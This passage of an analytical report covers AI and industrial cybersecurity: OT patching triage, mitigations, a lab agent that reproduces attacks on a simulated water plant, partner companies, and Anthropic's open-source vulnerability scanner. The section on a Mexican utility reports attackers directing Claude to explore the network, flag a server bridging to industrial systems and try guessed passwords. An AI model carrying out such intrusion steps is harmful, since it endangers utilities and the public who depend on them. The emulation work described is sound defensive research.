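Leaving a flaw open is often the right decision, though. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the company's annual review, reports that about 3% of the OT vulnerabilities of 2025 needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or some other protective measure, and 27% did not justify any work. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counted 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities with high or critical severity scores in 2024 and 2025, of which only 29 were confirmed to have been weaponized.

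Both companies sell help with choosing what to fix. The count of 29 is a minimum, because a plant without good logs may never learn how an intruder got in. The share could also rise if AI makes it easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Still, an engineer with hundreds of unfixed flaws probably needs to know which few matter at that plant more than a list of new ones.

### What a plant does when it cannot patch

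The work starts with an inventory. In its guidance for OT owners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes this as a regularly updated list of an organization's systems, hardware and software, which the owner then sorts by function and importance. Without an inventory, a utility that reads about a flaw in a particular controller cannot tell whether it owns that controller.

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends disconnecting industrial devices from the public internet. Attackers can find these devices with ordinary search tools, and many of the devices still have their default passwords. The agency advises changing those passwords immediately, which costs almost nothing. For staff or contractors who need remote access, it advises a private connection with a strong password and a second proof of identity.

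Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another. A utility can put a firewall between its office computers and its controllers, with a buffer network in the middle for data the office needs, such as daily water use. The flaw in the controller remains, but someone who has broken into an office laptop can no longer send the controller a command. A plant can also put a gateway in front of old devices to check messages from other parts of the network, but the gateway does not stop an intruder who is already behind it.

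Monitoring is meant to detect intruders who get past the other defenses. The software learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when, for example, a computer that has never programmed a controller starts programming one at night. Someone has to be there to read the alarm, and it helps if that person can run the plant by hand. During the attacks on American water systems in July 2026, the town of Braham, Minnesota, lost its water flow. According to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026), workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

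Manufacturers often don't explain which of these measures would work against a particular flaw. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reports that a team of eight analysts reviewed all of the nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Only 13.4% came with specific instructions that a plant could follow instead of patching. For most of the rest, the manufacturer's advisory offered no alternative.

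The team then tried to fill the gap by working out, for a subset of the catalog, how an attacker would use each flaw and which general defense would block that method. They found 252 workarounds for 198 vulnerabilities, most commonly segmentation. The result is promising, but the researchers rated the workarounds' effectiveness by their own judgment and had not yet tried them on industrial equipment.

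Huff and colleagues also found that about 65% of the catalog's entries could plausibly turn up in an industrial plant, although only two were explicitly for industrial control software. Most were for ordinary products such as Windows, web browsers and firewalls. A model that is good at finding flaws in common software may therefore be more useful to a plant than its limited exposure to controllers suggests.

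Many plants still lack basic protections. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its 2025 assessments, and adequate monitoring in only 46%. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026*, a study with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, counted nearly 20 million OT-related devices visible on the public internet. Dragos and Palo Alto Networks are both CIDP partners that sell OT security, and the plants Dragos assesses are not a random sample, but the figures are consistent with what the government agencies describe.

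### Where a language model can help

A model is probably most useful for the reading and writing that these measures require. Huff and colleagues found that 74% of the advisories were ordinary web pages, not structured files that software can match to an inventory. A model can read these pages, extract the affected versions and compare them with the plant's inventory. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the catalog's entries by product type. A model could also draft an inventory from purchase records and configuration files, although somebody would still have to walk around the site to find any controllers missing from those records.

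Segmentation is harder to delegate. Claude could study a record of network traffic and propose firewall rules that allow only the connections in that record. If the record covers a month in which the backup pump never started, the rules might block the command that starts it, and the staff would find out in an emergency. An engineer who knows the plant has to check the rules for such cases, and also has to check any test plan or instructions for manual operation that a model drafts.

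A utility needs money to replace unsupported controllers, to buy gateways, spare test devices and monitoring sensors, and to pay someone to answer alarms at night. Anthropic gives most of its security aid as usage credits, which cannot pay for any of this. The credits can save a skilled engineer many hours of work, but a town without such an engineer has nobody to judge whether the model's advice is safe to follow.

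### The experiment on a simulated water plant

In a narrower experiment, Anthropic and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested whether a model could speed up adversary emulation, the rebuilding of known attacks to test defenses. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that defenders usually receive only a written account of an attack. Reproducing it by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

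The laboratory built an agent called ALOHA, which uses Claude and Caldera, a free program for simulating attacks. ALOHA turns a defender's description of an attack into steps, runs them against an isolated copy of the target, and corrects its own errors.

The attack on the simulated water plant had more than 100 steps. In one test, ALOHA generated about a million tokens. Even at the price Anthropic later set for Mythos Preview, that output would cost a small fraction of the usual bill, though this excludes the model's input and the work of building ALOHA.

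Anthropic says the reported three hours were spent reconstructing the attack, while PNNL's release at one point describes them as the time needed to defend against it. Anthropic's version is safer because the several weeks that the laboratory compared it with are also for reconstruction. That comparison is an estimate, not the result of a head-to-head test with human experts. Neither organization gives the number of runs or how many succeeded, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

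It is also unclear how much of the test concerned industrial equipment. Loc Truong, who led the project, says in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the attack gave a regular user privileged access. The security feature Claude bypassed is part of Windows. Intruders need such steps to reach a controller, but the published details show little about how well Claude understands the controller itself.

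A simulated plant leaves out much of what makes repair difficult. The researchers know which devices it contains and can restart it at any time, and no one depends on its water. A real plant may have a controller missing from its inventory, a contractor's forgotten remote connection and a manufacturer that takes months to approve a change. The experiment also cannot show whether a tired operator on a night shift would notice the attack, or whether a new firewall rule would cause problems during a flood.

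Truong said people should next test ALOHA on other types of systems. The team also wants to use it to check whether a patch stops an attack or leaves another way in. That would be closer to the CIDP's work, because a plant could learn that a fix was incomplete before using a scheduled shutdown to install it. The researchers hoped to release ALOHA as open source but were unsure whether they would get permission.

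### Evidence of AI in attacks on utilities

Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported in August that AI was not fundamentally changing how attackers break in, but experts said it reduced the time and knowledge needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before targeting it.

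An intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico offers detailed evidence for this view. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Gambit recovered the attackers' material, and Dragos examined more than 350 items from it, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analyzed the stolen data.

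The attackers entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial systems and identified it as an important target, though it had no instructions about such equipment. It then tried to log in with a long list of likely passwords. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the OT network.

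The case shows that a model can point out industrial equipment to intruders who were not looking for it. A login page stopped these attackers before they needed to know how a water system works, so the case does not show that they could have operated the equipment. The evidence therefore falls short of the claim by Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in Cybersecurity Dive (2026), that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge".

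NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory that American agencies issued in August, warns that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers looked for devices that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and developing their methods to prepare for later disruption. The advisory does not name the AI model or describe a plant that the scripts disrupted.

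Other attackers did cause disruption that summer. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI lists coordinated attacks on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. CISA confirmed that attackers targeted over 100 water utilities in July, though SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* describes most of these incidents as reconnaissance or attempts to gain access. In some towns, the attackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Axios cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant.

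These reports do not establish that AI played a part in the disruption. Axios links the AI-generated scripts to the water attacks through the type of device involved, which suggests but does not prove that the same people used the same tools. In the Mexican case, where the use of AI is well documented, the industrial systems kept running. Investigators may also have missed some uses of AI, since they cannot always tell who or what wrote a script, and many controllers keep few logs.

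Stronger claims about AI and infrastructure are mostly forecasts. In April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* described it as "a matter of when, not if" malicious hackers would gain some of Mythos Preview's abilities. Dragos expects defenses that rely only on keeping intruders out to become less effective as models improve. But it says its investigations have not found AI independently breaking into and disrupting infrastructure, and that current models provide no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

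The forecasts are plausible, because the Mexican attackers got help with the knowledge they lacked. It is harder to judge how much difference this will make. Skilled groups cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, long before such models existed, so AI may matter most by bringing less skilled attackers closer to what those groups could already do. Many of them would probably look for exposed devices and weak passwords first. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, wrote on LinkedIn that the August advisory was the first he had seen from the agency about AI scripts aimed at OT. He added that the advisory recommended well-known defenses and not the use of AI in response, according to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors*.

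## The eleven founding partners

Operators buy many of these defenses from outside companies, and the CIDP's 11 founding partners sell most kinds. Four partners are consultancies, two are general security companies, three specialize in industrial security and two make equipment. The table combines Sabin's list with the ties to Anthropic that the companies or the press reported before October. A dash means the launch coverage mentions no earlier tie, though the company may already have been using Claude.

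| Partner | What it mainly sells | Earlier tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Consulting and IT projects | Partner network; AI evaluation agreement (September 2026) |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Consulting for the US government | – |
| Deloitte | Consulting and auditing | Partner network |
| PwC | Consulting and auditing | – |
| CrowdStrike | Software that detects attacks on computers | Glasswing launch partner (April 2026) |
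| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and network security | Glasswing launch partner (April 2026) |
| Dragos | Industrial monitoring and incident response | Later member of Glasswing |
| Nozomi Networks | Industrial monitoring | – |
| Insane Cyber | Tools for finding intruders in industrial systems | – |
| Hitachi | Power, rail and industrial equipment | Strategic partnership (May 2026); Glasswing (June 2026) |
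| Rockwell Automation | Controllers and the software to program them | – |

Hitachi and Nozomi Networks published statements about joining. Sabin and Johnson list all 11 companies but don't describe each one's task, so outsiders mostly have to infer the other nine companies' roles from what they already sell.

### Consultancies

A consultancy might help a utility draw up its equipment inventory, plan the separation of its office and industrial networks, and manage the contractors who do the work. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC have large staffs and regular contact with the senior managers who approve budgets. But they don't write the software inside a controller, so a flaw they find with Claude still has to go to the manufacturer.

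Booz Allen Hamilton earns nearly all its revenue from the US government, so its work in the program may focus more on federal sites, such as military bases with their own power and water systems, than on town utilities. Deloitte and PwC are also auditors, and US rules limit the consulting that an auditor may sell to a listed company it audits. A large utility that either firm audits might have to hire a different partner for some of the work.

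The Next Web's *Hitachi partners with Anthropic to deploy Claude across 290,000 employees* counts Accenture and Deloitte in Anthropic's partner network, whose members help customers put Claude to use. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a separate September agreement with Accenture on the independent evaluation of frontier AI. The agreement is part of Anthropic's commitment to have evaluators work inside the company, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

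Accenture may therefore help to judge Anthropic's models while recommending them to power companies. If its evaluators found that Claude sometimes wrote dangerous patches, they could hurt a service their colleagues were selling. Large consultancies often keep such teams apart, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because both teams would depend on good relations with Anthropic.

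### General security companies

CrowdStrike's software monitors the computers and servers it runs on for signs of an attack. Palo Alto Networks is best known for firewalls, which a plant can use to separate its networks. Both companies work mainly on ordinary IT, but IT security also helps protect plants, because the attackers at the Mexican utility began in the office network and many of the known flaws that could turn up in a plant are in products such as Windows.

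Anthropic named both companies as launch partners of Project Glasswing in April, so they had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six months before the CIDP began. Dragos and Hitachi joined Glasswing later, so all four partners could get access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models without the CIDP. For them, the new program probably adds the on-site engineers, the threat research and the contact with other partners.

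CrowdStrike's updates reach many customers, which spreads the benefits of good updates but also the damage from faulty ones. In July 2024, a faulty update to its software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The incident did not involve Claude, but it gives plants good reason to test even a large, experienced partner's changes on a spare machine.

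### Industrial security specialists

Dragos and Nozomi Networks both sell software that monitors industrial networks for unusual activity. Nozomi offers sensors for network traffic, wireless signals and individual devices, and its markets include airports, mines, railways and water utilities. When it announced its part in the program, Nozomi cited more than a decade of work in OT security and said it would help operators with their use of AI. It could, for example, advise a utility on which network data to keep out of an outside AI model.

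Dragos also investigates attacks, and it openly described Claude's part in the one on the Mexican utility. The CIDP benefits from a partner willing to publish such a finding, as long as the partnership doesn't make Dragos more cautious about publishing the next one.

Insane Cyber is probably the smallest of the 11. Its tools help analysts search industrial computers and networks for traces of intruders. These searches could expose the footholds that state-sponsored groups already have.

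Several of the partners compete for many of the same customers, including Dragos with Nozomi and CrowdStrike with Palo Alto Networks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter that called on security and technology companies to share threat intelligence. In the CIDP's working groups, a company might readily share the signs of a known attacker but withhold a good method of directing Claude, since it can sell the method.

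### Equipment makers

Rockwell Automation makes PLCs and the software engineers use to program them. Besides fixing flaws in its own code, it could address the exposed controllers in the FBI's advisory, for example by shipping new ones with remote programming switched off. Rockwell doesn't need an AI model to make that product design decision.

Hitachi's relationship with Anthropic is the best documented of the 11. In May, Hitachi (2026) announced a strategic partnership covering engineering, operations and cybersecurity for infrastructure sectors such as energy. Hitachi also planned to give its roughly 290,000 employees access to Claude.

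Hitachi joined Glasswing the following month. Hitachi (2026) announced that its Cyber Center of Excellence, an in-house group of security experts, would find and fix flaws in software that Hitachi builds and maintains for infrastructure, including energy systems. Under the CIDP, Hitachi is also supposed to share its knowledge of industrial equipment, and some of the companies in the program sell competing services.

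### Hitachi's work with Google Cloud and OpenAI

Hitachi (2026) announced on June 5 that it was joining Glasswing, and within 12 days it had also announced security work with two of Anthropic's competitors. On June 10, Hitachi (2026) said it would offer customers Google Cloud's security products together with its own experience in railways, energy and finance. The products include Wiz, which looks for risks in cloud systems, and consulting from Mandiant, which specializes in cyber threats.

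The OpenAI announcement followed on June 17. Hitachi planned to access OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders (Hitachi, 2026). It would first use the models on systems it provides, an approach it calls "Customer Zero", and then apply what it learned more widely. Engineers from the two companies would also work together on modernizing old software, starting with financial institutions. Hitachi's engineers therefore work with engineers from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

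Hitachi gave all three security projects to the same Cyber Center of Excellence. A team with three suppliers can test the same code with each supplier's models. This is probably a better way to find flaws than relying on Claude alone, because the models' findings overlapped so little in Echo's test.

クラウド Watch's *日立、防御・運用の実践知とフロンティアAIを活用した「ソースコードセキュリティ診断」「ペネトレーションテスト」を提供* (2026) reports that on November 12 Hitachi announced two commercial services that use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. One examines a customer's source code, and the other is penetration testing, which resembles red teaming.

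Anthropic evidently accepted a founding partner that was already working with its competitors on security, and that partner went on to sell services based on several companies' models. The other ten partners may not have the same freedom.

### Who sells to whom

An operator typically pays a partner for an inspection, a product or a yearly service. A partner that uses Claude in this work buys it from Anthropic, unless Anthropic covers the cost, which it had not promised to do at launch. Even free access could lead to sales later, because a partner that builds a service around Claude has a reason to keep using it.

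Anthropic already sells through service companies. Millward (2026) interviewed Steve Corfield, the company's head of business development and partnerships, in *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*. Corfield said customers increasingly wanted service providers with proven case studies and clear returns on investment. A successful repair at a power company would make a good case study. The Next Web described Anthropic's agreement with Hitachi as a step in "a deliberate march into enterprise and industrial markets".

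The partners' commercial interests could affect their advice. Suppose a town has left a controller open to the internet. Disconnecting it and changing the password costs little and earns a partner almost nothing, whereas a monitoring contract brings in money every year. The town may well need both, but it should disconnect the controller and change the password first. A manufacturer might similarly be tempted to recommend a new model when Claude finds a flaw in an old controller, instead of writing a patch.

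Partners also have reasons to be honest. A manufacturer that exaggerates a flaw to sell a replacement risks losing a customer of 20 years, and a rival may point out the exaggeration. An operator with a competent engineer can also protect itself by asking for evidence that an attacker could use each flaw at its own plant. Small utilities are more exposed to bad advice because they often have nobody on staff who can ask for that evidence.

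### The case for commercial partners

The August letter asked security and technology companies to make AI-powered defense "accessible and deployable for critical infrastructure operators". Anthropic backed the letter, so it is hardly independent support for Anthropic's program. The request is still reasonable. A water utility cannot do much with a powerful model if nobody there knows how to use it on a control system, and the partners employ people who could learn to do this.

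The Next Web's article on the May agreement argues that Hitachi's 110 years in infrastructure give it credibility that AI companies lack, and that Anthropic's emphasis on safety answers the distrust that has slowed the use of AI in regulated industries. The point about Hitachi is stronger, because a plant manager who has used its equipment for decades knows how that equipment behaves but has little evidence about how Claude behaves in a plant. However, operators who trust Hitachi may check Claude's findings less carefully than they should.

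A profitable service is also more likely to last than a donation. Anthropic could cut a charitable program in a bad year, but partners with paying customers would want to continue, with Claude or another model. This makes the "long-term" part of the Mission somewhat more believable for the CIDP than if the program depended entirely on Anthropic's generosity.

### Small utilities and dependence on one supplier

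The companies that keep the service going also have a reason to favor customers who can pay. Sabin and Johnson mention no fund for utilities that cannot afford a partner. Anthropic did name a sum for another program on the day it launched the Cyber Mission, committing $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

Publicly owned utilities may get some help from two other Anthropic offers. StateScoop reported that Anthropic's June program for state and local governments offers up to $15 million in usage credits, enough for 150 governments at the maximum of $100,000 each. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. On October 27, Anthropic announced a 40% discount on several Claude products for government partners. The discount could help a town that uses Claude itself, but neither offer covers a founding partner's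 fees.

The other objection is that the program could make infrastructure dependent on Anthropic. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* made this argument about Glasswing, saying it locks important institutions into Anthropic's models and tools. The article also linked Glasswing to Anthropic's preparations to go public.

The article names Microsoft and Google among the locked-in institutions, which weakens the argument because both companies develop their own models. Hitachi is not locked in either. A partner would have to adapt its tools and repeat its tests to change models, but a large company has the resources to do so. The operator has less control, because it may not know which model its security firm uses and might have to change firms to change the model.

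A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June letter in which more than 30 professionals from industry and academia asked the US administration to free one of Anthropic's models, partly because network vulnerabilities needed to be patched. A partner that uses only Claude could lose its main scanning tool during a similar dispute, and its analysts would have to return to slower methods or learn to use another model.

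Claude will miss some flaws, and if all 11 partners rely on it, they may miss many of the same ones. A utility that hires two partners to get a second opinion could then pay twice for largely the same opinion. It would do better to ask whether the second partner uses a different model, or at least has analysts who examine the system without seeing Claude's results.

### Who is not on the list

No operator, government agency or trade association is among the founding partners. Several of the largest makers of control systems are also missing, including Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB, Honeywell and Emerson. Mitsubishi Electric, another controller maker, is not a founding partner itself but is linked to the program through Nozomi Networks, which it agreed to buy in September 2025.

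Some organizations outside the list have access to Anthropic's models. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports that Glasswing's June expansion brought in infrastructure providers. Anthropic planned to add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original group of about 50.

The lack of operators among the founding partners could still affect what Anthropic learns from the CIDP, since the partners will judge the results as sellers. A security firm might count a released patch as a success, while a plant manager might care more about how many hours the pumps were off. The partners can ask their customers about this, and publishing the answers would be useful.

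The missing equipment makers matter in practice because they write the patches for their own products. A plant with Siemens controllers, the target of the AI-generated scripts in the August advisory, could hire Dragos or Deloitte to look for flaws in the controllers, but neither firm could make Siemens patch them faster.

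## How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic emails OSS Scanner's results directly to a project's maintainers, without going through the CIDP's partners or the equipment makers, so nobody needs a manufacturer's permission to look for flaws in a library the manufacturer uses.

### Who can join

Anthropic modeled its entry criteria on those of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it crash). Anthropic accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and to users' security. It considers whether an attacker could reach the code remotely, as with a library that reads files from strangers, and how many people and other projects depend on it. It also looks at a project's age, license, popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and how often developers update it. Brand-new projects and forks (copies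 of a project that other people develop separately) usually don't qualify.

Popularity is a poor guide to industrial importance, since thousands of controllers can run a library that few programmers have heard of. Anthropic partly allows for this by considering which sectors rely on a project and inviting maintainers to explain why it matters. A good candidate might be open62541, a library for a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. Claude has already found a high-severity flaw in open62541, which appears on Anthropic's public list of disclosed flaws.

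On October 10, two days after the launch, the German site KIberblick counted nine enrolled projects (*OSS Scanner: Anthropic verschiebt die Triage*, 2026). They included Bitcoin Core, the software installer Homebrew, and the encryption libraries Botan and NSS. None of the nine is specifically industrial, though a manufacturer could build an encryption library into a controller. Claude had already found flaws in Botan and NSS, so those two teams probably knew roughly what to expect.

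Only a core maintainer can enroll a project. Anthropic checks each applicant's role by hand, because otherwise a stranger could enroll the project and receive working attacks on it. The maintainer applies by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a shared collection of code, in the scanner's GitHub repository. The request adds a folder for the project, with the address of its code and an email contact. It must also include a Dockerfile, a script that installs everything the program requires and builds it in an isolated environment. Anthropic can withdraw its acceptance at any time.

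### From the scan to the report

The models work with both the project's source code and the program built from it, so they can read the code for mistakes and then run the program to see whether an attack works. This should help them find flaws like the one in wolfSSL's certificate check, which a fuzzer would probably miss because accepting a forged certificate doesn't cause a crash.

The scan runs without internet access. This presumably stops a model that is writing attacks from reaching other people's computers, but the scan may also miss flaws that appear only when the program communicates with an outside service.

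According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), maintainers can guide the scan by specifying what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would be useful. Much of this guidance describes the project's threat model. Suppose a program assumes that only an administrator can edit its settings file. A model that doesn't know this might report a critical flaw that an attacker could exploit only by editing the file, which would already require administrator access.

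After the scan, AI agents cross-check the findings, and the project receives a bundle of reports. Each report describes a suspected flaw and includes a reproducer, which is an input or small program that serves as a proof of concept. Where possible, it also includes a suggested patch and identifies the change that introduced the flaw.

The agent usually finds that change by bisection. It tests a version halfway through the project's history for the flaw, then repeats the process within the half that must contain the change. With 1,000 changes to search, this takes about ten tests. Maintainers can use the result to identify which releases contain the flaw, and a manufacturer can use it to work out which of its products need an update.

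Later scans look for flaws in new code and flaws that earlier scans missed. Pogorelec reports that how often a project is scanned again will depend partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

A maintainer who has received too many reports can pause them by changing one line in the project's configuration file, or leave by deleting the project's folder. Both changes also require a pull request. A project that leaves goes back to receiving only reports from Anthropic's standard process, in which people check the findings first.

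### What human review adds

In the standard process, Anthropic has one of six outside security firms triage each finding and write the report for the maintainer. By November 2, the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had examined and rejected the rest.

Findings wait for a reviewer, and even confirmed flaws may go unreported for a while because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them all. OSS Scanner removes both delays, but as a result, some of the reports it sends are wrong.

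Suppose a project receives 100 unreviewed reports and 94 are correct. The maintainers still have to check all 100 because they don't know which six are false, but the low error rate spares them the frustration of repeated false alarms.

The maintainers may do this work faster than the security firms, though, because they know the code. They could dismiss a mistake in minutes that an outsider would need a day to recognize. A good reproducer also helps, because an engineer can run it and watch the program fail. But many maintainers are volunteers, unlike the firms' paid reviewers.

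| | Standard process | OSS Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Projects in which Claude finds a flaw | Projects that enroll |
| Check before sending | An outside security firm | AI agents |
| Volume | Anthropic tries to agree on a pace before sending many reports | A bundle of reports, with the option to pause |
| Deadline for publication | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | None, unless Anthropic later confirms the finding |

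OSS Scanner makes a regular service of the unreviewed reports that Anthropic had previously sent on request.

### Disclosure without a deadline

The table's last row shows a large difference in how much pressure maintainers face. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the policy for reviewed reports, sets the new deadlines of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can request another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity.

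An unreviewed report from OSS Scanner has no disclosure deadline. This is fair to maintainers, who might otherwise have to disprove a false report before Anthropic published it. Pogorelec writes that if Anthropic later confirms the finding through its standard process, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers.

The November policy change made this less clear. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) exempted findings that no person had reviewed from the shorter deadlines. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings instead. Most likely they still have none until someone confirms them. It is harder to tell whether a serious scanner finding confirmed in 2027 would get 90 days or 30.

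KIberblick objects that a real flaw can get lost in a pile of reports when there is no deadline and nobody follows up. The flaw then stays in the maintainers' inbox and Anthropic's database, while the software's users don't know about it.

Anthropic's argument for shorter deadlines strengthens this objection. The company wrote that it was seeing more cases of different people or models finding the same flaw, and that it no longer expected a flaw to stay private for months. If so, an attacker's model might well find a flaw while the report about it sits unread in a maintainer's inbox. Anthropic could reduce the risk without publishing any details, for example by sending a reminder after 60 days or having a person review the most serious unanswered reports.

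Anthropic has not kept strictly to its deadlines for reviewed reports either. In November, it was still holding back serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. A scanner report with no deadline could presumably wait much longer.

### The pilot test

Anthropic's main evidence for the scanner's accuracy comes from an early version. Penetration testers, the same people who normally check Anthropic's reports, assessed 97 findings from 48 projects, all of which were rated high or critical. Pogorelec gives the results:

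| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but already known or a duplicate of another finding | 11 | 11% |
| False | 1 | 1% |

The flaw was therefore real in 96 of the 97 cases. Anthropic forecasts that more than 90% of the scanner's findings will be correct, which is more cautious than the pilot's result if duplicates count as correct, as they do in Anthropic's standard process. A maintainer might not count them, since a report of a known flaw still takes time to read and match to the earlier one. If duplicates don't count as correct, the pilot's figure is slightly below 90%.

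In their accounts of the test, Pogorelec and KIberblick do not explain how Anthropic picked the 97 findings. If it picked them at random, one false finding in 97 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to nearly 6%. If it picked the best-documented findings, the result would be less representative of an ordinary bundle. The sample also averages only about two findings per project, so it shows little about what happens when one team receives dozens.

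KIberblick notes that the test covered only the two highest severity levels. Nobody has published how many medium and low findings a project can expect or how often they are correct, and the site argues that these lower-severity findings cause much of the tedious work in triage. A maintainer can run the reproducer for a critical flaw and see at once why it matters, but may need an hour to decide whether a minor one deserves a fix.

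The reviewers also worked on Anthropic's behalf, though they had little obvious reason to be lenient, since their usual job is to reject bad reports. Having the 48 projects' own maintainers judge the findings would be more convincing, because maintainers know which inputs an attacker can control.

The published results also don't cover the suggested patches, the flaws the scanner missed, or the hours a maintainer needs per report. The hours may matter most to a team deciding whether to enroll. The newer models in the current service may do better than the early version on all three, but the pilot results can't confirm this.

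### What maintainers reported

Several maintainers praised the reports they had received from Anthropic. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said that Anthropic's, including the raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, which an engineer can verify right away.

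Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said his project received 74 reports, of which all but two were valid and five became CVEs. That 97% accuracy is close to the pilot's result and presumably isn't limited to the most serious findings. But only about one valid report in 14 led to a CVE. The others may still have been worth fixing, since a small bug can become dangerous when somebody changes the code around it. Even so, if each report took an hour to check, the 74 would have occupied one engineer for nearly two working weeks.

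Other maintainers complained that reports exaggerated the severity of flaws or misread their project's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and wrote that it "can't guarantee the scanner will be perfect". A count of false findings does not include these mistakes, because the flaw exists even if it is much less serious than the report claims. An inflated rating can still lead a maintainer to put off more urgent work. Projects can now give the models guidance meant to address this problem, but maintainers have to write it, and a team may never have written down a threat model that all its members understand.

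Anthropic chose which comments to publish with the launch, so they are not a fair sample. They also come from well-organized projects. OpenSSL and wolfSSL are both backed by companies whose engineers can examine difficult reports during working hours. Their experience is good evidence that the reports can help such teams, but much weaker evidence that they can help a library maintained by two people in the evenings.

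### The terms of use

The scanner's agreement makes maintainers responsible for checking every report and every patch before they change anything. According to KIberblick, the agreement warns that Anthropic may suggest patches "that are incomplete or that impair or break functionality". The risk is real, since Mierczuk and colleagues found the same kinds of mistakes when they tested models on difficult flaws. Even when a reproducer works, a maintainer should still be careful with the patch that comes with it.

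Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report, and the $1,000 cap limits anything else it might owe. Maintainers are used to such terms, because most open-source licenses offer users no warranty either. But if a maintainer accepts a faulty patch and a manufacturer ships it, a plant could lose a day's production and have little chance of recovering the money from Anthropic or the maintainer.

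Under the agreement, the reports are also Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep them secret until they have fixed the flaw. This protects users, but it could be awkward for projects that normally discuss bugs in the open, where any volunteer can offer to help. The few people allowed to see a report may have the least time to work on it.

Anthropic writes that eligible projects have "little downside" to signing up, which fits poorly with its advice that the service is for teams already keeping up with serious reports. The advice is sounder, because a team with a backlog would have to keep a growing number of possible exploits secret while it tried to work out which were real. The team can pause new reports, but somebody still has to check the ones it has already received, since they may describe real flaws.

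## How many of the flaws Claude finds get fixed

In the year to November 2, 2026, Claude produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Anthropic publishes both numbers on a public dashboard, together with the steps in between:

| Stage | Findings | Share of an earlier stage | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – | 100% |
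| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | 15.8% |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed | 4.9% |
| Reported directly, without review | 3,225 | – | 8.5% |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | – | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports | 1.7% |

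### From candidates to patches

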